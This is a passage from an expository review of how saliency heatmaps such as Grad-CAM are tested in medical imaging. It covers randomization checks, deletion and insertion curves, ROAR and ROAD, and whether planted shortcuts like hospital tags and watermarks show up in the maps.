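Grad-CAM can also be more consistent across training runs than between trained and random weights. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained classifiers to detect foreign objects such as buttons in chest X-rays and counted how often the hottest point of the map landed on or near one. For a ResNet-34, this happened 54.5% of the time on average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and 9.3% of the time with fully random weights. For another architecture, EfficientNet-B0, the rate was 77.1%. These averages don't show whether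 two networks' maps agreed on any particular X-ray.

Inconsistent maps are a practical problem for a hospital that updates its software, because the heatmap for the same patient may change even when the diagnosis doesn't. But this inconsistency is weak evidence that the maps are unfaithful. Two networks can reach the same accuracy while one relies on the drain and the other on the lung, and faithful maps of them would differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the explanations to match. Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a map should depend only on the input image. An edge detector would meet that standard and score 1 for both repeatability and reproducibility, because it never uses the network. XRAI was the most consistent method but failed the randomization test on both datasets, so its consistency may not mean that its maps are faithful.

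### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments could have caused some of the failures. Each MNIST image shows only a handwritten digit. A trained network uses the digit, and a network with random weights may also respond most strongly there because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps can then look alike even if the saliency method depends on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show one centred object.

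They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever one belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape or the digit, whichever the network had learned to name, and only the espresso in the paired photographs. A random network's map covered both photographs. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so there was no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

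Yona and Greenfeld rely on a few examples compared by eye, and they did not test Grad-CAM. Their examples do refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network. But on ordinary photographs, a viewer still could not tell a trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps from a random network's. For chest X-rays, the equivalent experiment would be to train one network to detect drains and another to detect collapsed lungs, then compare their maps of patients who have both.

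### Noise and leftover structure

The test can also reward bad maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to a factor in the SSIM formula:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, which makes the whole factor about zero. A method that produced new random dots each time would therefore get a nearly ideal score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which helps plain gradients look sensitive to the weights.

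However, even a faithful map may stay partly the same when the last layer is randomized, because the feature maps below that layer don't change and Grad-CAM can build its heatmap only from them. In the earlier example, one feature map has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and the other has 2 in the bottom right. If both weights are drawn from the same normal distribution around zero, the larger activation makes the top left cell the hottest more often, in about 43% of draws compared with 32% for the bottom right. In the remaining 25%, both weights are negative and the map is blank.

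In ResNets, connections that skip layers carry information past the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomization test but better at picking out regions that, when blurred, lowered the network's output. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

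### What follows from a pass or a fail

Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, addressed the problem of setting a limit by measuring a ceiling and a floor for the similarity between maps. They took six pretrained networks, three convolutional and three transformers, and trained only a final linear layer on photographs of cattle. They made the maps with Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and a related product of gradients and activations for the transformers. Maps made with two halves of their 25 trained final layers correlated at 0.950 to 0.983, and this was the ceiling. The floor came from comparing maps of different animals with the same diagnosis.

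Randomizing the final layer reduced the correlation with the original maps to between 0.025 and 0.191. Randomizing only the last block of the pretrained network reduced it to between −0.070 and 0.105. Both results are clear passes, and Grad-CAM also passed a randomization test on chest X-rays in 2026.

By contrast, maps from LeGrad, another method for transformers, barely changed when Valerio and Ticona randomized the last block. They still correlated with the originals at 0.938 to 0.958, although the predicted class changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the network. The maps became unrelated to the originals once all the blocks were random, so LeGrad depends on some of the weights. But a map that barely changes when the diagnosis changes cannot explain that diagnosis, and Valerio and Ticona left LeGrad out of their published heatmaps.

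A map that fails in this way cannot explain what the model has learned in that setting. It may still highlight the right place, as with the lone digit, but it would have done so without the training. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it marks what the classifier relies on. Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong cells in networks with a separate weight for each position, yet it would usually pass even there, because random weights produce different gradients and therefore a different map.

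A saliency map can pass the randomization test without showing which cue the network relies on. Valerio and Ticona shrank their cattle photographs to 4 by 4 pixels, far too coarse to show a blister, and a simple classifier still recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, apparently from the way people had framed the pictures. Their six networks may have used the same cue or the blisters themselves, and the maps could have passed the test either way.

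## Does removing the highlighted region change the prediction?

A perturbation test checks a heatmap by removing the region it highlights and running the classifier again. If the classifier relies on a chest drain, blanking out the drain should lower the predicted probability of pneumothorax more than blanking out part of the shoulder. Because this test changes the image rather than the weights, it comes closer to measuring reliance than the randomization test does.

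### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko defined the two most common versions of this test in *RISE* (2018). Deletion starts with the full image and removes pixels or patches, hottest first. The researcher records the class probability after each step and then calculates the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good.

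Suppose an X-ray consists of four patches, and the classifier gives a pneumothorax probability of 0.9 for the full image and 0.1 for a blank one:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In map order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. In map order, the average height of the curve during the first step is 0.7, which contributes 0.7/4 = 0.175 to the area, and the four steps add up to 0.375. This area has to be compared with the area for a random order, because every order ends with a blank image. A useless map could also give 0.375 if the classifier fails as soon as any patch is missing.

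Deletion and insertion can disagree when the image contains redundant evidence. For example, a classifier might give a probability of 0.9 if it sees either the drain or the edge of the collapsed lung, and 0.1 if it sees neither. A map that ranks the drain first and the lung edge last gets an insertion area of 0.8, the best possible, because restoring the drain alone raises the probability to 0.9. But its deletion area is also 0.8, which is poor, because the probability stays at 0.9 until the last patch is removed. A map that ranks the two cues first and second gets a deletion area of 0.4.

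The size of the removed pieces also matters. Removing a single pixel hides little because its neighbours look almost the same. A variant called IROF (iterative removal of features) divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, ranks the regions by their average heat, and replaces them one at a time with the mean colour. The score is the area above the curve, so higher is better.

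### Images unlike any in training

The main objection to these tests is that an image with blanked patches is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. A black square over a lung doesn't look like healthy tissue, and it might even resemble the dark air of a pneumothorax. If the predicted probability changes, the cause could be either the missing evidence or the image's unfamiliar appearance.

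Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original network must have failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

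The remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the pixels a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and those four were ranked last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first features removed were useless, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

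Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random order under ROAR on photographs, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since they had to train five networks on each of 540 modified datasets.

Retraining can also give a faithful map a poor score. Suppose a classifier relies on the drain and the map highlights it. If ROAR removes the drain from every X-ray, the new network may learn to recognise the collapsed lung instead and do almost as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone. This seriously limits ROAR's ability to detect shortcuts, because a shortcut usually appears together with real signs of the disease.

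*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, a long, thin gap across the chest would reveal that there had been a drain.

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (remove and debias) to make the gaps left by removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and it doesn't require retraining the classifier. The filled area blends in with its surroundings, but it doesn't recreate the anatomy that the drain was covering.

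In a transformer, researchers can remove image patches by masking attention. The masked patches get a weight of zero when self-attention mixes the tokens, so nothing from them reaches the rest of the network. Researchers don't have to choose a replacement colour, and masking creates no artificial edges. However, a transformer trained only on complete images may still make odd predictions when half of an image is missing.

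### Is random order a fair comparison?

Grad-CAM was among the best methods under ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, in both *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Its small lead over the method proposed in the later paper may have come from its smooth maps, because the lead nearly disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

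Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that this is a general problem. They removed half the pixels from each photograph in a bird dataset, without using a heatmap, and retrained the network. The new network reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole beak or wing, whereas scattered gaps leave parts of everything visible.

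They then blurred the maps from several saliency methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps were already coarse.

A coarse Grad-CAM map can therefore outperform scattered random removal partly because the areas it removes are large clumps. A fairer baseline would remove equally large clumps, for instance by using another patient's heatmap.

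### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the way patches are removed. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. They used seven methods to make heatmaps for a single transformer. For each test sample, they removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the model's confidence.

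They removed patches in four ways. Black and white masks set brightness ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of any test image. A third mask used the darkest value in each image, and the fourth technique was attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas for random order and three of the saliency methods. One of these, Gradient Attention Rollout, weights the attention in each layer by the gradients of the class score, then combines all the layers.

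| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masks, Grad-CAM was barely better than random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the intervals were clearly separated, at 0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM and 0.479 to 0.546 for random order. The model and heatmaps were the same in both tests, so a researcher who used only black masks could have concluded that Grad-CAM was no better than chance.

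The likely reason is that the black patches wiped out the prediction almost at once, whatever order they were added in. With black masks, all the methods, including random order, scored between 0.346 and 0.358. These scores are averages over three classes, so a model that gave every image the same three probabilities would score exactly 1/3.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking. With that method, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 on insertion, compared with 0.505 for random order. Grad-CAM also clearly outperformed random order when the masks were white or set to the darkest value, so its advantage doesn't depend on attention masking.

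Poolpol and colleagues also tested a version of Grad-CAM that averages the maps for all three classes and ignores the sign of the gradients. These maps have the same coarse grid as ordinary Grad-CAM, so they help check whether the shape of the gaps explains its result. Their deletion area was 0.475, close to the 0.512 of random order, so coarseness alone probably doesn't explain the 0.336 of ordinary Grad-CAM. The check is imperfect because the averaged maps also looked more spread out.

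Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using the gradients of a single class. Maps based only on attention weights, which are the same for every class, scored 0.407 and 0.413, worse than ordinary Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four kinds of removal. Its guarantee of matching the true contributions doesn't cover this transformer.

The model was mediocre, classifying 57% of the test samples correctly and finding 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful to the model however good the model is. This is true, but a more accurate model might use different evidence, perhaps a small lesion instead of the general look of the tissue, and Grad-CAM might be better or worse at showing it. They acknowledge that their ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

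### The lung CT study

Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that Grad-CAM is much less faithful on vision transformers. The study compared a ViT-B/16 with four convolutional networks on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients.

Panboonyuen defines faithfulness as the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted pixels are faded towards zero, but the paper reports no results for this measure or for its measures of localization and consistency. Its only results table covers classification performance and speed.

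The heatmap evidence is ten example slices, which Panboonyuen describes mostly in the transformer's favour. The transformer's maps marked malignant lesions precisely, although in one normal slice the map highlighted the background. The maps of a DenseNet-161 often highlighted the edge of the image, which Panboonyuen interprets as a possible shortcut. If the network did rely on the edge, the fault would be in the network, and the map would be correctly showing what the network used.

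The lung study reports no faithfulness scores, so there is no measured disagreement between the two studies to explain. If it did report them, the scores could differ because the studies use different data and remove pixels differently, or because of the transformer layer the maps came from, which Panboonyuen doesn't state.

### Other transformers and convolutional networks

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, do provide measurements. They trained four transformers on photographs of blood cells and on breast ultrasound images, then compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout:

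| Deletion area (lower is better) | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Grad-CAM had the better insertion score in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. On ViT and Swin, Gradient Attention Rollout had the better deletion score for both kinds of image. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that Grad-CAM was consistently better.

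The choice of transformer can therefore reverse the ranking even with the same images and test. Grad-CAM did best on DINO, a transformer first trained on unlabelled images. Poolpol and colleagues built their breast MRI model on DINOv3, a later model in the same family, so the two most favourable results come from related networks. The way these networks learn might explain the results, but two cases are too few to tell.

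Barekatain and Glocker did not include removing patches in random order, which makes the networks hard to compare. Swin's 0.82 could mean that Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong patches, or that Swin stays confident almost regardless of which patches are missing.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM ranked higher on the transformer ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, both overall (first versus fourth) and on CT images (average rank 4.00 versus 7.78). Panboonyuen concluded the opposite, but these ranks combine six measures, including how stable a map is when the image changes slightly.

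The individual measures are less favourable to Grad-CAM. On the transformer, it had the worst deletion score of the 11 methods on all three CT datasets, although it had the best insertion score on two of them. Its deletion areas ranged from 0.246 to 0.294. Kowsar and colleagues included a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths as a lower bound on performance, and even this did better, at 0.102 to 0.250.

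One possible reason is that, without retraining, scattered gaps disturb a network more than solid ones do, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiment with 90% of the pixels missing. Maps made of scattered dots would then get good deletion scores whether or not the dots are in the right places. Retraining biases the scores the other way, in favour of maps that leave solid gaps.

Random masks can even score higher than saliency maps. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports an insertion test on convolutional networks that starts with a blurred image and sharpens the hottest areas of the map first. It measures progress by the amount of information in the image instead of the number of pixels. On brain MRI, random masks got the highest score, 0.705. On chest X-rays, they scored 0.683 and Grad-CAM scored 0.594. The researchers concluded that the metric was unstable.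 Random masks sharpen a few pixels everywhere, which may help a network more than one sharp area does.

These results do not show that Grad-CAM is generally more faithful on either type of network. Researchers would have to test both types on the same images with the same removal method, and compare the effect of removing the regions each network's maps highlight with the effect of removing random regions of a similar shape.

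### What a good score leaves out

On some models, including the breast MRI transformer, removing patches in Grad-CAM's order scores clearly better than removing them in random order. This is evidence that the patches Grad-CAM ranks highest matter to those models. But the score also depends on how researchers remove patches and which baseline they use, so scores from different protocols are not comparable. The same applies to tests of models trained to produce particular heatmaps.

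Even an excellent score doesn't show that a map is complete. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches, not their heat values. Suppose one map gives the drain a heat of 1 and the lung edge 0.98, while another gives them 1 and 0.02. If both rank the remaining patches in the same order, they get identical scores, even though a radiologist would see only the drain on the second map.

Deletion also favours maps that leave out evidence against the disease. Suppose a drain raises the pneumothorax score by 2, normal lung markings lower it by 1, and the shoulder has no effect. The probability falls fastest if the drain is deleted first, then the shoulder, and the lung markings last. A map therefore gets the best deletion score by ranking the markings below the shoulder, even though the classifier relies on the markings and not the shoulder.

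Removing a patch removes everything in it, so if the drain and the leaked air share a patch, a good score doesn't show which of them the classifier uses.

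## Can a heatmap reveal that a model uses a shortcut?

Chest drains and collapsed lungs often occupy the same part of an X-ray, so it is hard to know what a faithful map should highlight. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an artificial shortcut, such as a hospital tag in one corner, to the training images of one class. After training a classifier, they paste the tag onto untagged test images and count how many predictions switch to that class. If most switch, the classifier relies on the tag, and a faithful map of a tagged image must highlight that corner.

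The researchers therefore know what the map should show before they draw it, which is not true of the randomization and perturbation tests. They still need to compare it with the map for a second classifier that doesn't rely on the tag, because tags are bright and have sharp edges, and a saliency method might highlight them whatever the classifier uses. Heat on the tag is evidence of a shortcut only if the second classifier's map shows much less heat there, or none.

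### A white square and a watermark

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple example in which Grad-CAM reveals a shortcut. Its classifier learned to associate a 5×5-pixel white square in the corner of an image with the label "automobile". Accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on those without it. When the square was present, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside it, compared with 96% of the time for plain gradients.

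On the clean images, Grad-CAM's hottest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. Adding a square there could change the output, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a person looking at one of these maps would see heat on ordinary background and have to guess what might have been there.

A larger experiment with other saliency methods was less encouraging. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and trained three kinds of classifier. For the first kind, the watermark predicted the label. For the second it was equally common in both classes, and the third never saw it in training. The table gives their AUROCs on three test sets:

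| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the first kind of classifier used the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image. For all three kinds of classifier, this ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for photographs with one. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the saliency method, while the difference in training between the first two kinds of classifier explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for the classifiers trained without watermarks.

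The researchers also re-encoded the images so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The images contained the same information and the classifiers did about equally well, but three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, at least for classifiers whose training images included watermarks. Those methods were evidently responding to pixel values. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which may be less sensitive to brightness because it uses the activations of a late layer and doesn't multiply by pixel values.

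Some of the heat on the watermark may still correctly show what the classifier uses. Suppose a watermark adds 0.3 to the brightness of a dog's fur. A classifier that uses the fur's brightness can improve by detecting the watermark and subtracting the 0.3. Its output then depends on the watermark, even though the watermark carries no information about the species. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a classifier that uses a suppressor could make it worse, and that a saliency map alone isn't enough to tell a suppressor from a shortcut.

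### Hospital tags and bright lines

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran earlier tests with planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray classifiers sorted children into five age groups, and the researchers added the tag "MGH" to the pre-puberty group's X-rays. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the class matching the cue. They counted a classifier as normal if adding the cue switched at most 10% of those predictions.

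They used SSIM to compare each saliency map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag:

| Similarity to the ideal map | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

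All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it when the classifier didn't. On the dog photographs, the two cases were almost indistinguishable. With plain gradients, the normal classifier even scored higher. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also gave the worst false alarms.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested Grad-CAM. They trained ResNet-50s to detect an enlarged heart on images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They added one of three cues to between 0% and 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so relying on it would not lower accuracy. The AUROC rose to almost 1 when every positive image had the cue.

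The maps were scored only on images whose prediction changed when the cue was added or removed, which confirmed that the classifier relied on the cue in each image. The score was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the hottest 10% of the map. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue. The best post-hoc method was SHAP, which hides groups of pixels and measures how the output changes. It scored very well on the tag but poorly on the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its decision on its own maps, had the best overall balance.

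Grad-CAM is less suited to this score than to the textbook's test, which only required the hottest point to fall on the white square. On a 7 by 7 grid, the hottest 10% is about five cells, but a line from the top of the image to the bottom crosses seven. Grad-CAM could not get a perfect score for such a line even if it highlighted nothing else. Its poor result therefore doesn't contradict its success with the square, because a coarse map can point to a small, isolated object much better than it can trace a long, thin one.

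### The COVID-19 classifiers

In the best-known success, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used saliency maps together with other evidence to show that COVID-19 classifiers were using text markers and the borders of chest X-rays. Nobody had planted these shortcuts. If the positive and negative images come from different hospitals, the style of the lettering can predict the label.

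The maps showed specific places to check. Testing a classifier at another hospital can show that something is wrong, and DeGrave told CLP Magazine that a model relying on shortcuts often works only in the hospital where it was developed. But a drop in accuracy could also come from a different scanner or a different mix of patients. Heat on the lettering suggests that the classifier is relying on the lettering.

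That explanation still needs confirmation, because letters are the kind of bright, sharp-edged object that the heatmaps highlighted in Clark and colleagues' experiments. The direct test is to change the lettering without changing the lungs and see whether the prediction changes.

A heatmap can also separate cues that usually occur together. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that its X-rays with a chest drain also had an "R" marker in the corner. Comparing patients with and without a drain can't show which of the two a classifier uses. Since the marker and the drain are in different places, a heatmap could suggest which one to erase first.

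### Cues without a place

Other cues, such as blur, are harder to erase. Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blur in the background of their images, and none of the four saliency methods reliably revealed it, even though the researchers knew it was there.

Clark and colleagues planted a shortcut by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. The classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on test images with the same pattern, but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. An ordinary heatmap can't single out this cue, because it is in every pixel. They therefore split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured the importance of lightness. For four of the five methods, the measured importance rose for bright images and fell for dark ones, whether or not the classifier had learned the shortcut.

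Like scanner type, a patient's sex can affect many parts of an X-ray at once. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui et al., 2025) trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Sex and age were each paired with the diagnosis in a fixed way in 90% of the training images. Accuracy was 82.6% on new images with the same pattern and 42.6% on images with the pattern reversed. This is strong evidence that the model relied on sex, age or both. The test required knowing every patient's sex and age, but it didn't require a heatmap.

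Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, found a way to use Grad-CAM even for this kind of cue, by pooling maps from the whole test set. They trained three classifiers on CheXpert:

- the classifier under test, whose training images with an effusion came almost entirely from women and whose other images came almost entirely from men
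- a reference classifier, trained on a balanced set
- a classifier that predicted the patient's sex

They divided every map into blocks, ranked the blocks by heat and took each block's median rank over the test images, which gave one list of ranks per classifier. They then removed from the tested classifier's list and the sex classifier's list whatever the balanced classifier's list could predict, and correlated the remainders. A high correlation means that the tested classifier departs from the balanced one in the places that matter for predicting sex.

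The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced, so the Grad-CAM maps contained information about the shortcut. But the blocks responsible were spread widely across the chest. In a parallel experiment using photographs of faces in which gender predicted hair colour, the blocks were concentrated on the lower part of the face.

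Achara and colleagues then used these results to adjust the classifiers without retraining them, turning down the feature maps in regions linked to the shortcut and turning them up in regions linked to the task. For ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% on faces, but only from 25.9% to 30.3% on X-rays. For InceptionV3, it fell slightly on X-rays. When they applied the same adjustments in random places, ResNet-50 averaged about 21% on both datasets. The result on faces is good evidence that the maps had highlighted the right region. The weak result on X-rays fits a cue that has no particular region, although the researchers point out that effusions also vary in position.

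### Suspected and unknown cues

Achara and colleagues' method needs labels for the cue, so it only works for a cue that is already suspected. The researchers also knew what they were looking for in the other planted-shortcut tests, but a developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't.

Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median was 3 with or without the warning.

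The heatmaps therefore made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only a warning combined with TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has chosen, so it can't find an unknown cue either.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more hopeful results, finding that post-hoc explanations often contain substantial information about a network's dependence on planted cues, but in a form that people often can't see. This suggests using software to look for patterns across many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining maps this way revealed planted shortcuts that ordinary performance tests could easily miss, because they were present in only a small fraction of images and had little effect on accuracy.

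Another approach is to group similar heatmaps and have a person inspect the unusual groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that this technique exposed photographers' watermarks in pictures of horses, but that it works only for cues that appear in similar places across images. The person also has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a legitimate pattern, which for medical images takes an expert. *RoentMod* (2025) cites the need for expert review of large sets of maps as a drawback, and instead tests for shortcuts by editing X-rays. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent does some of the reviewing by scoring a highlighted structure from 0 to 10 on how clearly it is a spurious cue, such as a wire or burned-in text.

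A developer can also search for unknown cues without heatmaps. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a model to describe images in words that distinguish them from other images. For photographs of skin lesions, the descriptions mentioned coloured calibration patches, which are more common next to benign lesions. The descriptions showed only that the cue was in the data. Removing the affected training images and retraining a classifier's last layer cut the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is evidence that the classifier had used the cue.

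A heatmap is most useful for suggesting a shortcut when the cue is visible, compact and in a predictable place. Adebayo and colleagues add that the image has to contain the cue and the map has to be for the class that the cue predicts. For example, a map of the "no pneumothorax" score might not highlight a drain that raises the pneumothorax score. Even when a heatmap suggests a shortcut, the developer still has to test it by changing the suspected cue and rerunning the classifier.

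### Clean maps

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut only if the image contains the cue, and this limit matters most for the patients at greatest risk. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch the researchers had added to the pictures. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so the map looked sensible even though the missing patch had caused the error. Similarly, if a classifier misses a collapsed lung because the image shows no drain, the heatmap has no drain to highlight.

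Comparing maps from different classifiers doesn't solve this. On hand X-rays without a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the classifier that relied on the tag with maps from the normal one. For three of the four methods, the SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they consider weak similarity. The maps differed, but maps from two separately trained networks often do, and nothing in these maps would have led a developer to suspect a tag.

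A model can also use a cue in the image that a clean map doesn't show. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes a controlled test in which the background served as a shortcut. The class activation maps were strongly concentrated, yet swapping the background changed about 74% of the predictions. With only the foreground visible, accuracy was 50% to 52%, no better than chance. One possible reason is that the last layer has a large receptive field, so information from the background can raise the score through a cell that appears to show only the object.

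## Does a heatmap that looks right mean the prediction is right?

Doctors often use a heatmap to check a single prediction, trusting it if the heat falls on the disease and doubting it if the heat falls elsewhere. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) advises radiologists that the model might be unreliable when the heatmap focuses beyond the tumour's edge or is mostly blue. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (2026) presents examples of bone tumours in which the maps highlighted relevant areas when the model was right and missed them when it was wrong.

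A few chosen examples can't show how reliably a sensible-looking heatmap indicates a correct prediction. Suppose a classifier flags 100 X-rays as showing a collapsed lung, and 50 of these flags are correct. If 45 of the correct flags and 45 of the wrong ones have sensible-looking heatmaps, a flag with such a heatmap still has a 50% chance of being wrong. Examples chosen only from the correct flags would make the heatmaps seem trustworthy anyway. Checking the heatmap helps only if wrong predictions tend to have worse heatmaps than correct ones.

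### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

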